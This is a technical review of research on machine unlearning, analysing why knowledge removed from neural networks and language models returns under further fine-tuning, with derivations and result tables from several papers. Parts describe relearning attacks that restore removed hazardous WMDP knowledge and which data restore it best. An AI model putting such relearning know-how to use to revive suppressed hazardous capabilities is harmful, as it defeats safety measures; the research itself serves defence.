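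The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction, that training reaches the same optimum from any starting point, and that κ never rises during training. Neural networks violate at least the first two assumptions. Even the network with two weights has a curve of perfect solutions, and the loss has zero curvature along it. The condition number there is infinite, so the limit is uninformative.

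An upper limit also can't guarantee slow relearning. Suppose the loss is a bowl with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the learning rate is 1, and two unlearned models both start with a loss of 0.5, one at a distance of 1 along the steep direction and the other at a distance of 10 along the shallow one. The limit is 50 for both, but the actual areas under the loss curve are 0.5 and about 25.

Distance does much better if we calculate the area directly. Adding up the loss in a quadratic bowl gives

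A = d² / ( 2η(2 − ηλ) ) ≈ d²/4η

when ηλ is small, so curvature almost cancels out. The three cases in the earlier table have areas of about 2.6, 263 and 250. The last two are nearly equal, although one takes 44 steps to reach the target and the other takes 2,300. Shallow bowls have a low loss that lasts a long time, while steep ones have a high loss that disappears quickly. Whether distance predicts recovery can therefore depend on whether researchers report a step count or an area. This result is for the loss, though, and the classifier experiments added up errors.

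Tran and Woo also varied the learning rate used for relearning. The ranking of methods was mostly stable across rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, but when the task was to forget whole classes, the scores were almost indistinguishable at the lowest rate. We would expect this if 100 epochs were too few for any of the models to relearn much at that rate.

The method did not slow relearning when tested with Adam. Tran and Woo added their techniques to two existing ways of stopping an image generator from producing nude images, then measured the delay before the models relearned. The delay fell from 538.0 to 517.2 for one and from 530.4 to 506.5 for the other, so the models relearned slightly faster. Tran and Woo attribute this to Adam's dynamics and list it as a limitation. The result fits the calculation above, in which Adam makes curvature nearly irrelevant, but the image generator also differed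 from the classifiers in its task and loss.

### Which activations relearning restores

In Xiao and colleagues' formula for language models, relearning reverses a share of about 1 − exp(−cσ_k²T) of the change in activation component k. The bowl gives almost the same form, with a recovered share of

1 − (1 − ηλ)^t ≈ 1 − exp(−ηλt),

so the variance σ_k² plays the part of the curvature. Recovering 90% of the change takes 2.3/(cσ_k²) steps, and a component with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many.

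The derivation treats changes in activations as proportional to changes in weights, which is reasonable only for small movements. It also assumes that a gradient step on one text shifts the activations on another equally easily in every direction. Under these assumptions, the training signal along a component grows with that component's variance. By the same reasoning, the squared effect of unlearning along component k is also proportional to σ_k², so unlearning makes its largest changes along the components that are relearned fastest.

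Xiao and colleagues add a reason why some changes may never reverse. Dominant components carry features shared by many texts on a topic, so the gradients from different texts reinforce one another. Minor components carry details of individual texts, and their gradients tend to cancel out when averaged over a batch, so extra training on related texts would not reverse changes to these components. All of this assumes that the relearning data have the same dominant components as the forget set, which is plausible for two halves of one forget set but less so for unrelated data.

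One test of the theory compared the effects of removing different sets of directions from the unlearning loss. The base method combined a gradient filter called CIR with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers to be at right angles to their original values. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was 37.2% with no directions removed, 31.6% with the 32 most dominant removed, 36.9% with the next 32 removed, and 37.6% with 32 random directions removed. The biosecurity questions showed the same pattern when eight directions were removed, with accuracy of 26.4% for the most dominant eight, 29.3% for the next eight and 29.7% for a random eight. The added resistance to relearning evidently comes from avoiding the dominant directions, not from shrinking the space in which unlearning can act.

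The models in this comparison had not all forgotten equally well before relearning, so Xiao and colleagues also compared two cybersecurity models that both started at about 24% accuracy. The one that avoided dominant directions rose to 32.6%, and the other to 38.9%. But the first had needed 208 unlearning steps to reach 24%, compared with 96 for the second, so it may also have moved farther from the original model. In that case, distance would partly explain why it recovered less.

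These tests support the claim that direction matters, but not the exact law. The theorem predicts how many steps each component needs to recover, whereas the tests measure the highest smoothed accuracy reached in relearning runs of fixed length. A direct test would compare recovery times for components of different variance and check whether they are proportional to 1/σ_k².

Xiao and colleagues also apply the bowl formula to the weights to explain why CIR works. They approximate the curvature along a weight direction as αβ, where α measures how strongly the layer's inputs vary along that direction and β measures how strongly its output gradients do. CIR removes the directions with the largest α and β from each unlearning step. The remaining displacement lies in shallow directions, so it shrinks slowly, as (1 − ηαβ)^t.

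### Flattening the forget loss

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights where the loss is low and stays low after any small change to the weights. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, by Fan and colleagues, applies this idea to forgetting. Let ℓ_f be an unlearning objective that is low when the model has forgotten, and ℓ_r the loss on the retain set. The method minimises

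max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) + γℓ_r(θ),

where γ balances forgetting against retention. The inner maximisation looks for the small weight change δ that would do most to bring the knowledge back, and training then makes the model forget even after that change. An exact search would be too expensive, so the method takes a single step of length ρ along the gradient. To a first approximation, this is the same as minimising

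ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖,

which penalises steep slopes in the unlearning objective around θu. Fan and colleagues tried other ways of smoothing the loss too, and reported that smoothing consistently made models more resistant to relearning on WMDP and MUSE.

If the search were exact and the objective stayed low throughout, no model within ρ of θu would have the knowledge. The relearn margin would be at least ρ. Siddiqui and colleagues' weight-space methods push the model away from θ0, whereas SAM tries to push it away from every nearby model that remembers. It can't do without distance altogether, since

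ρ ≤ m ≤ d.

A model that is only 1 away from the original cannot have a margin of 2, however flat its surroundings.

Flatness may not be enough, for two theoretical reasons. First, Rosati and colleagues point out that a flatter loss allows a larger stable learning rate. In the quadratic bowl, halving every curvature doubles the steps at a fixed learning rate, but doubling the rate cancels the effect. Second, SAM flattens the loss only within a small radius, and relearning may soon move the weights outside it. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) use SAM in a method that stops unlearning once the forget loss reaches a set level. They warn that robustness to small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

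The experimental results are mixed. Xiao and colleagues added SAM to several unlearning methods, then retrained the unlearned models on four fifths of the forget set. The figures below are accuracies on the remaining fifth after this retraining, first without SAM and then with it. The third dataset consists of questions about the dates of twentieth-century events.

| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | Dates of events |
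|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| NPO | 57.1% → 57.7% | 66.7% → 61.9% | 63.4% → 62.9% |
| RMU | 54.6% → 53.5% | 49.8% → 49.0% | 64.3% → 65.6% |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5% → 49.2% | 47.6% → 33.0% | 37.4% → 36.6% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% → 28.5% | 29.7% → 31.4% | 39.4% → 36.9% |

SAM made little difference to RMU alone, and NPO models recovered nearly all their accuracy with or without it. Two of the twelve comparisons show a large gain, both in combination with CIR. The biosecurity gain came with a fall in general knowledge, from 63.7% to 57.2% on the MMLU benchmark. The cybersecurity gain came with no such fall, and its 28.5% is better than the 31.6% from Xiao and colleagues' own method. Flattening may therefore work better once unlearning avoids the steep directions, but the pattern does not hold across all three datasets.

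In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, SAM slowed relearning only slightly, if at all. On the biosecurity questions, models unlearned with NPO alone took 66, 40 and 46 steps to relearn at 5, 10 and 30 times the lowest learning rate. With SAM added, they took 73, 43 and 63. The first two differences are within the variation between runs, and the third is uncertain because the NPO count varied by about 25 steps. At the lowest rate, accuracy after 510 steps was 45.6% with SAM and 50.6% without.

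Yan and colleagues tested a more elaborate method, PRISM, on the Harry Potter books. It smooths the loss over weights, as SAM does, and uses a classifier trained on the model's activations to push forgotten text well into the region that the classifier labels harmless. They then retrained the models on samples of the forget set and measured how much of the wording and how many of the facts came back. The last row shows a method that had removed almost nothing, so it indicates what full recovery would look like.

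| Method | Wording after 50 steps | Wording after 100 | Facts after 50 | Facts after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 3.2 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 34.1 |
| NPO with SAM | 3.5 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 35.4 |
| PRISM | 0.7 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 33.0 |
| Task Vector | 99.2 | 99.2 | 33.5 | 34.3 |

After 100 steps of relearning, PRISM's factual recall was back to about the level of the model that had forgotten almost nothing, and it hardly changed when Yan and colleagues removed the weight smoothing. Recall of the wording was still far below that level, scoring 6.8 with smoothing and 16.7 without it. Smoothing seems to have delayed the return of long passages without stopping the knowledge in them from coming back. Some of the recall may also be new learning, because the relearning data came from the forgotten books.

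The early differences in factual recall may partly reflect general damage to the models. After 50 steps, the NPO model with SAM scored 8.7 on retained material, compared with 32.6 for plain NPO and 46.6 for PRISM. A model that does this badly on retained material will also recall few forgotten facts. By 100 steps, all three scored above 60 on retained material, and the difference in factual recall had disappeared.

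*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses SAM to remove hallucinations from models that handle images and text, with the aim of making the removal withstand relearning. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* gives a theoretical reason to treat forgetting differently from ordinary training. SAM normally discourages a model from memorising noise, but it stops doing so when it fits the forget set.

It is unclear whether flattening the loss around a model's weights makes the model resist relearning even when it lies no farther from θ0. SAM takes its gradients at shifted weights, so it may move the model to a different place as well as a flatter one, and comparing NPO with and without SAM does not separate the two effects. A fair test would compare flattened and ordinary models that have forgotten equally well and lie equally far from θ0. It would also use a range of learning rates, in case the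 flattened models relearn just as quickly at a higher one.

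## Why training on unrelated data restores forgotten knowledge

Premise 4 is that ordinary training tends to bring forgotten knowledge back, even when the training data do not contain it. Researchers have tested this with data ranging from pieces of the forget set to meaningless filler text, and how to interpret a recovery depends on which data they used.

### Five grades of relearning data

| Relearning data | Example | What else could explain a recovery |
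|---|---|---|
| Part of the forget set | Four fifths of the forget set, with a test on the remaining fifth | The two parts may share information |
| Same topic | General facts about Harry Potter's friends, with a test on passages from a novel | The facts may help the model guess the answers |
| Retained data | Other airplanes from the same image collection, with a test on the forgotten airplanes | The model may get better at recognising the whole class |
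| Same format, other content | Questions asking for some authors' names, with a test on other authors' names | The model may only relearn how to phrase an answer |
| Truly unrelated text | Lorem Ipsum, with a test on facts about celebrities | Training may repair general damage from unlearning |

Comparison with a retrained model does not show whether the unlearned model regained specific knowledge or only its general ability, so researchers also need scores on retained material. Training data can also be unrelated to the forgotten material in topic but similar to the test in format. For example, everyday instructions and replies may have the same format as test questions about a forgotten news story.

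In 2024, three groups reported that training on loosely related data restored forgotten knowledge. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a language model unlearn an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel. The word overlap between the model's output and the true text, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.19. Fine-tuning on general facts about the three main characters raised it to 0.78. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn the business questions in the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, then reversed the effect by training on other subjects such as chemistry. This shows that the topic need not match, but both subjects come from the same benchmark, so the format may have helped. Łucki and colleagues also found recovery from data that shared little information with the forgotten material.

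Hu and colleagues also compared several grades of data in an artificial test. They trained a model to memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, then made it unlearn the pair. They then fine-tuned it on various texts, none containing "Mark", and checked how often it wrote "Mark" after "Anthony".

| Relearning text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| English name lists ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
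| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No training | 0% |

Training on women's names restored the forgotten knowledge better than training on Japanese text that included the cue "Anthony", so both the text's resemblance to the original lists and the presence of the right word mattered. Recovery also depended on how strongly the model had linked the two names. After 17 steps of relearning, the success rate was 100% if the pair had occurred seven times in the training data, 23% if it had occurred three times and zero if it had occurred once.

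### The pull back towards the original model

A short calculation explains how data can restore something they do not contain. Suppose the original model minimises the loss L_D on some data D, which is roughly true of the data it learned from. The gradient of L_D is then zero at θ0. Close to θ0, the gradient grows in proportion to the displacement:

∇L_D(θu) ≈ H(θu − θ0),

where H is the matrix of curvatures of L_D at θ0. One gradient step on D therefore moves the unlearned model by about

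−ηH(θu − θ0).

Because curvature varies with direction, training on D undoes the displacement only in the directions that the loss on D is sensitive to. If the curvature were the same in every direction, this step would point straight back to the original model.

Suppose a model has two weights, and let (x, y) be its displacement from θ0. The loss on D is ½x², which depends only on the first weight, while the forget loss is ½(x + y)², which depends on both. If unlearning moves the model to (1, 1), the forget loss rises from 0 to 2. Training on D then shrinks x to zero and leaves y at 1, which cuts the forget loss to 0.5. This reverses three quarters of the increase, even though D holds no information about y. Further training on D would not remove the remaining quarter.

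Other displacements can start with the same forget loss and end very differently.

| Displacement after unlearning | Distance | Forget loss | Displacement after training on D | Forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (−1, 3) | 3.16 | 2 | (0, 3) | 4.5 |

The second and third models are equally far from the original, but one recovers completely and the other doesn't recover at all. In the last case, training on D makes the forgetting worse, because the change in x had been cancelling part of the change in y.

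To a first approximation, one step on D changes the forget loss F by

−η ∇F · ∇L_D,

so the knowledge starts to return when the two gradients point in similar directions. Researchers can measure this angle in a real model before any relearning.

The strength of the pull also depends on how much unlearning damaged the model's performance on D. Near θ0, if unlearning raised the loss on D by ΔL, the gradient can't be larger than

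√(2λ_max ΔL),

where λ_max is the greatest curvature of L_D. If unlearning did not raise the loss on D at all, D exerts no pull. This is why some newer methods try to place their edits where retained data cannot reach them.

For text that the original model never saw, θ0 is not a minimum of the loss, so the gradient there has some nonzero value g₀. A training step on the new text moves the weights by about −η(g₀ + H(θu − θ0)). The g₀ term fits the model to the new text and could raise or lower the forget loss. The second term pulls the weights back toward θ0, as before. This calculation assumes the model is near θ0, so it is only a rough guide after heavy unlearning.

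### Erasing clauses from small networks

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, tested recovery in networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. They trained two-layer networks on logical formulas such as

(x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₅ ∧ x₆ ∧ x₇ ∧ x₈) ∨ …,

which is true if all the variables in at least one bracketed clause are true. Each clause plays the part of one piece of knowledge. Some neurons in the first layer learn large positive weights on the variables of a clause and so detect it, while others suppress false alarms.

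The formulas had four to eight clauses, each with four to eight variables. Kodama and colleagues erased one or two clauses with gradient ascent and with two other methods:

- The task-vector method trains a copy to be better at the target clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model.
- Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original on data that leave out the target clause.

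They chose settings that stopped a network from recognising the target clause but not the other clauses. They then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 epochs and recorded when it first recognised 80% of examples of the target clause. The fine-tuning examples satisfied the target clause, only other clauses, or a mixture of all of them.

| Method | Fine-tuning data | Median epochs, separate variables | Never recovered | Median epochs, shared variables | Never recovered |
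|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Target clause | 7 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | All clauses | 9 | 0% | 8 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | Other clauses only | 37 | 54% | 25 | 17% |
| Task vector | Target clause | 10 | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| Task vector | All clauses | 10 | 0% | 6 | 0% |
| Task vector | Other clauses only | 14 | 17% | 6 | 0% |
| Distillation | Target clause | 17 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
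| Distillation | All clauses | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| Distillation | Other clauses only | – | 100% | 59 | 94% |

"Shared variables" means that some variables appeared in more than one clause. Gradient ascent has a median of 37 epochs in a setting where more than half of its runs failed to recover, so the medians must cover only the runs that recovered.

The rows for other clauses test premise 4. Networks unlearned with gradient ascent or task vectors often regained a clause that was absent from the fine-tuning data. They regained it sooner and more reliably when clauses shared variables. The pull calculation predicts this, because sharing variables makes the loss on the other clauses more sensitive to the weights that unlearning changed. But more than half of the gradient-ascent networks with separate variables never recovered the clause, so premise 4 is only a tendency, even in these experiments.

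The distilled networks are the closest to a retrained control, since they started from random weights and never trained on the target clause. Fine-tuning on other clauses almost never taught them the target clause, so it is unlikely that the other networks simply learned it from the new data. Fine-tuning on the target clause itself took 7 epochs after gradient ascent, 59% fewer than the 17 it took after distillation. The distilled networks were far from the original, but they had also never held the knowledge, so they do not show that distance protects a model.

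One weakness is that the 80% threshold counts only correct detections. A network that had become more likely to answer "true" to everything would also pass, and the published results don't include the false alarm rate after recovery. The distilled networks' failure on the same data counts against this explanation but does not rule it out, because those networks encode the clauses differently.

Kodama and colleagues also measured the cosine distance between each neuron's weights before and after unlearning, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones. The distance was at most 0.002 for gradient ascent, at most 0.017 for task vectors and about 1 for distillation. Gradient ascent thus left the weights closer to the original than task vectors did, yet its networks recovered later and less often on other clauses. This is the opposite of what we would expect if closeness to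 the original weights made recovery easier, although cosine distance ignores changes in the length of the weight vectors.

### Random drift or a directed return

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for recovery on other clauses. Unlearning might have been so shallow that almost any small change to the weights would undo it. Alternatively, training might move the weights back toward their values before unlearning, because different clauses rely on shared features.

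To decide between them, they took each neuron's weights on the variables of one clause as a short vector. Let d₀ be the difference in this vector between the original and the unlearned network, and d_f the change during fine-tuning. They split d_f into a part parallel to d₀ and a part perpendicular to it, and reported the parallel fraction,

‖d_f∥‖ / ‖d_f‖.

For task vectors, the average fraction was between 0.91 and 1.00 in every setting. Kodama and colleagues concluded that random drift does not explain recovery well and that the weights tend to return to their original encoding.

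The measure cannot establish the second point because it is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A neuron that moves directly back toward its original weights and one that moves directly further away both score 1.

The vectors also have only four to eight entries. Two random directions have an average parallel fraction of about 0.42 in four dimensions and 0.29 in eight. The reported values are well above that, but there is another reason to expect high values. The variables in a clause play interchangeable roles, at least when clauses do not share variables, so training will tend to change a neuron's weights on all of them by similar amounts. Both vectors will then lie roughly along (1, 1, 1, 1) or its opposite. Any change that treats the variables alike will score close to 1, and only the sign, which is missing, would show whether the weights were moving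 back toward their earlier values.

The gradient ascent results in the appendix are less uniform. The average fraction is 0.85 to 1.00 for erased clauses but falls as low as 0.71 for the other clauses. After fine-tuning on other clauses only, the average for those clauses was 0.96 to 0.99 with separate variables and 0.77 to 0.83 with shared ones. We would expect this drop if the interchangeability of the variables had inflated the figures for separate variables. A signed cosine would settle whether it did, as would testing whether random changes of the same size also restore the clause.

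### Topic or format

Results from BLUR's graded texts at first seem to show that topic matters most. Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answers to forgotten questions reappeared after one epoch of relearning, using a word-overlap score from 0 to 1. These are the scores for models unlearned with NPO.

| Forgotten material | Unlearned | After closely related text | After loosely related text | After Lorem Ipsum |
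|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Facts about 200 famous people | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Hu and colleagues write that relearning raised the score for every dataset and method. Their results for famous people contradict this, because relearning on Lorem Ipsum lowered the score for all three unlearning methods they tested. The same results also fit poorly with the explanation by topic, since loosely related text about popular car brands restored as much knowledge as text about films and celebrities did.

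*Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that the relearning sets differ in size, so one epoch means more gradient steps on some than on others. Recovery also fluctuates from step to step. When the experimenters gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, the advantage of closely related text largely disappeared. On Harry Potter, Lorem Ipsum did about as well as either of the other texts. Taking the best score favours sets with erratic results, but the unequal step counts were still a flaw in the original comparison.

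Their alternative explanation is syntax, meaning the form of the sentences. They measured the similarity of two strings as

1 − d / (length of the longer string),

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one string into the other. They then separated form from topic on TOFU. The model had to forget ten authors, and the test asked for their full names. One relearning set had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second had questions asking for the names of different authors, whom the model was meant to remember. Its average similarity to the test questions was 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the first set.

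| Relearning steps | Names recovered, same authors | Names recovered, same format |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

A retrained model recovered no names from either set at any of these points, so the recovery came from knowledge that unlearning had left behind. The scores appear to be based on ten names, so the difference between 80% and 70% is one author. The zeros in the middle column are more surprising, because many of those questions and answers contain the forgotten names.

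In the unlearned model, the average gradient on the same-format questions was much closer in direction to the average gradient on the forgotten questions than the average gradient on the same-author questions was. This held for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, and it is the condition for recovery in the pull calculation.

The alignment arises because unlearning mostly suppressed the phrasing of the answers. Nearly all the forgotten answers begin with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning raised the loss on these words much more than on the names. When the experimenters supplied the phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time, without any relearning. Training on questions about other authors' names restores the stock phrase, and the model then produces the forgotten name. Models that had only learned to refuse such questions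 recovered even faster.

The format-matched questions came from the retain set, so this test alone can't separate the effect of format from that of retained content. A second test used new material. It targeted ten Harry Potter questions, and its format-matched set asked similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday. Training on this set raised the quality of the model's Harry Potter answers to about the original level, and sometimes above it. Training on a text about Harry Potter that answered five of the ten questions had little effect.

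Syntax explains the BLUR results less convincingly. On Harry Potter, the three relearning texts have similarities of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 to the forgotten material. That fits their equal performance, but the measure probably isn't detecting grammar, since it gives Latin-like filler about the same score as English prose. Shared form strongly influences relearning when the forgotten answers follow a fixed template, as in TOFU, but we can't assume it matters as much for knowledge learned from varied sources.

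As a remedy, the experimenters rewrote the questions to be forgotten in many forms before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on these, training on the same-format questions restored none of the names, and supplying the opening phrase no longer produced them. They did not report using a relearning set with equally varied phrasing, which would be a harder test.

### Text with nothing in common

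In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of three types of data on one unlearned model with six billion weights. They first used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code, which reduced the model's accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to zero. They then fine-tuned it on different amounts of data, given here as percentages of the size of the forget set.

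| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on unrelated text (general-domain samples chosen to differ from the forget set) restored 83% of the lost accuracy. This took far more data than training on the forget set, but only slightly more than training on the retain set.

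This is weaker support for premise 4 than it seems, because the model had almost certainly collapsed. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure cut accuracy on retained text from 65.5% to 6.2%. A collapsed model has a high loss on every kind of text, so training on any text moves it back towards a working state. It will then predict abstracts and code better whether or not it regains anything specific to the forget set. Xu and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much accuracy general ability alone would give.

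They also tested three models that still worked after unlearning with gradient difference combined with WAGLE, which updates only the weights with the most influence on forgetting. For relearning, they trained the models on as much unrelated text as the forget set contained.

| Model | Forgotten text: original | Unlearned | Relearned | Share of loss regained | Share regained on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
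| Yi-6B | 78.9% | 27.8% | 31.5% | 7% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3% | 48.5% | 53.2% | 16% | 41% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.4% | 42.6% | 49.8% | 21% | 28% |

Recovery was much smaller in these models, and in each, the unrelated text repaired a larger share of the damage to retained text than to forgotten text. Both results fit the pull calculation, in which training on data mainly affects the damage that unlearning did to performance on those data. Xu and colleagues are right to call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible", because a longer run might change these results. In the collapsed model, unrelated text had restored very little accuracy at 30% of the forget set's size, but most of it at 100%.

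In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, Klochkov (2025) studied a model that had memorised the MUSE news articles and then unlearned some of them without collapsing. Fine-tuning it on Magpie, a general collection of instructions and replies that is unlikely to overlap with the news, led to a large recovery of the forgotten knowledge.

| Score | Original | Retrained | Unlearned | After instruction data |
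|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about forgotten articles | 64.2 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Verbatim recall of forgotten articles | 56.3 | 21.8 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| Questions about retained articles | 55.2 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 40.0 | – | 33.2 | 40.8 |

After fine-tuning on unrelated instruction data, the question-answering score on forgotten articles regained about three quarters of what it had lost. The unlearned model could already answer questions about retained articles almost as well as before unlearning, so general damage does not explain this recovery well. Verbatim recall hardly changed, plausibly because instruction data resemble a question-answering test much more than a test of continuing an article. The retrained model did not go through the same fine-tuning, so part of the rise could still come from better question answering in general.

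Klochkov's unlearning method was also meant to avoid directions in which the loss on general web text is steep. Leaving out a damping term, each of its steps approximates −γH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the unlearning loss, γ the step size and H the curvature of the loss on web text. Training on the same web text afterwards would then move the weights by

−ηH(−γH⁻¹g) = ηγg,

which is a step straight up the unlearning loss. Dividing by the curvature reduces the damage to retained abilities, but it leaves a pull that directly opposes the unlearning. To remove the pull, a method would have to avoid moving at all in the directions that web text is sensitive to, and instruction data could still be sensitive to others.

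## How relearning time grows as the weights drift

Unlearning methods differ in much more than how far they move the weights, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of distance. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, instead followed one kind of training over a very long run. They used ordinary fine-tuning on a narrower set of data, not an unlearning method, and measured distance, internal representations and relearning time at successive checkpoints.

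### A grammar with half its rules deleted

The data come from the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four rounds there is a string of 16 tokens. In the main experiments, every symbol at every level has six alternative rules, which work like synonyms because they give different pairs with the same meaning. No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the grammar can work back from a string to the rules that produced it. Level 1 rules produce the tokens, and level 4 rules expand the starting symbol.

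Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for each symbol and continued training the model on sequences that used only the other three. This cut the number of possible sequences from about 11 trillion to 344 million. The new data contained no new rules, and the loss had no term that specifically penalised the deleted ones. This second stage of training ran for up to 10 million steps.

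The behavioural test measured how often the network used a deleted rule in the 8,192 sequences it generated at each checkpoint. The original network did so about half the time.

To test representations, they took a sequence x built from kept rules and swapped one part for a deleted synonym, giving a sequence Rx. Both should lead to the same next token. They compared the network's activations on the two sequences with

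q = (1/n) · E[ĥ(x) · ĥ(Rx)],

where ĥ is the standardised list of n = 512 activations just before the output. A value near 1 means that the network treats the deleted rule as equivalent to the kept one. As a check, they trained a simple classifier to read a symbol from the activations, using only kept rules, and tested it on deleted ones. Guessing would be right once in 24 times.

### Behaviour changes long before representations

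The network soon stopped generating deleted rules, starting with level 1 and ending with level 4. The time this took at level ℓ was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol. With k = 3, levels 2, 3 and 4 take about 1.7, 3 and 5.2 times as long as level 1.

Luo and colleagues explain this by the size of the training signal. At level 1, a given token originally had about six possible partners, each with a probability of 1/6. Fine-tuning leaves three, each with a probability of 1/3. The squared changes in probability add up to

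3(1/3 − 1/6)² + 3(1/6)² = 1/6.

At higher levels, more combinations of rules lie between the context and the next token, so deleting rules changes each prediction less. This explanation assumes that training only adjusts how the network uses its existing features. When Luo and colleagues tested a linearised network, which cannot change its features, it matched the real timing only at level 1. They call the reason for the pattern at higher levels an open problem.

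The representations hardly changed during this period. The similarity q stayed close to 1 until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude more steps, then fell at about the same time for all three levels tested. Until then, the network could still use deleted rules in a context to predict what came next. Even after a context containing deleted rules, it continued with kept rules and did not start generating the deleted ones again.

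This resembles the pattern on the line between original and unlearned language models, where verbatim recall fades before factual recall, but the grammar gives much better evidence because the probes measure the network's internal state. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap with a recovery test. Accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. Retraining on half of the old data then restored accuracy on the other half to nearly 100%, and the same retraining at the end of training on the new task restored it to 96%. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at one moment cannot show whether knowledge has been erased or hidden.

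### Steady movement and accumulated noise

Luo and colleagues proposed that the two changes have different causes. In their account, fine-tuning on kept rules steadily pushes the model away from generating deleted ones. It doesn't steadily push the model toward or away from representing them, so those representations change only through random variation between batches of training data.

The proposal makes a testable prediction about the learning rate η. Adam's steps move each weight by at most about η, a limit derived in *Adam* (2014), so t steps in one direction move a weight about

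ηt.

If the direction is random, most of the steps cancel. The squared displacements add up to about η²t, so the typical displacement is

η√t.

At a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam takes about 100 steps in the same direction, or 10,000 in random directions, to move a weight by 0.01. Adam averages recent gradients, which makes noisy steps smaller but also makes successive steps point in similar directions. Over a long run these two effects roughly cancel, so random drift still grows as η√t, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps.

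The number of steps needed for a given displacement is therefore proportional to 1/η under a steady gradient and to 1/η² under noise. The predictions for the three rates tested, relative to the usual learning rate, are as follows.

| Learning rate | Steps to suppress behaviour | Steps to lose representations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 3.3 times as many | 11 times as many |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0003 | one third | one ninth |

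The results matched. When Luo and colleagues plotted deleted-rule use against tη, the curves for the three rates overlapped, and the curves of q overlapped when plotted against tη². The relative distance from the original weights also followed tη² late in training, when it grew in proportion to √t, so doubling the distance at that stage takes four times as many steps.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021) provide a theoretical basis for two such timescales in plain stochastic gradient descent in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. The weights settle near a connected set of minima in about 1/η steps, and noise then moves them along that set over about 1/η² steps. Some of this later movement can be systematic, for example towards flatter minima, so a match with tη² doesn't prove that the drift is random. The growth with √t is better evidence, because systematic drift at a constant speed would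 increase the distance in proportion to t.

*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) found that distance from the starting weights grew only as the logarithm of the number of steps during early training, so growth with √t is not universal either.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether representations fade because training keeps suppressing the deleted rules. They changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose probability was already below about 0.03% of the most likely token's. Use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but q fell along the same curve as before, so continued suppression did not cause the representations to fade.

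Noise also suggests why a low learning rate preserves old abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on English and then fine-tuned on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. At low learning rates, the number of steps this took was proportional to 1/η, as for behaviour in the grammar. Putting t = C/η into the noise formula gives a displacement of

η√(C/η) = √(Cη).

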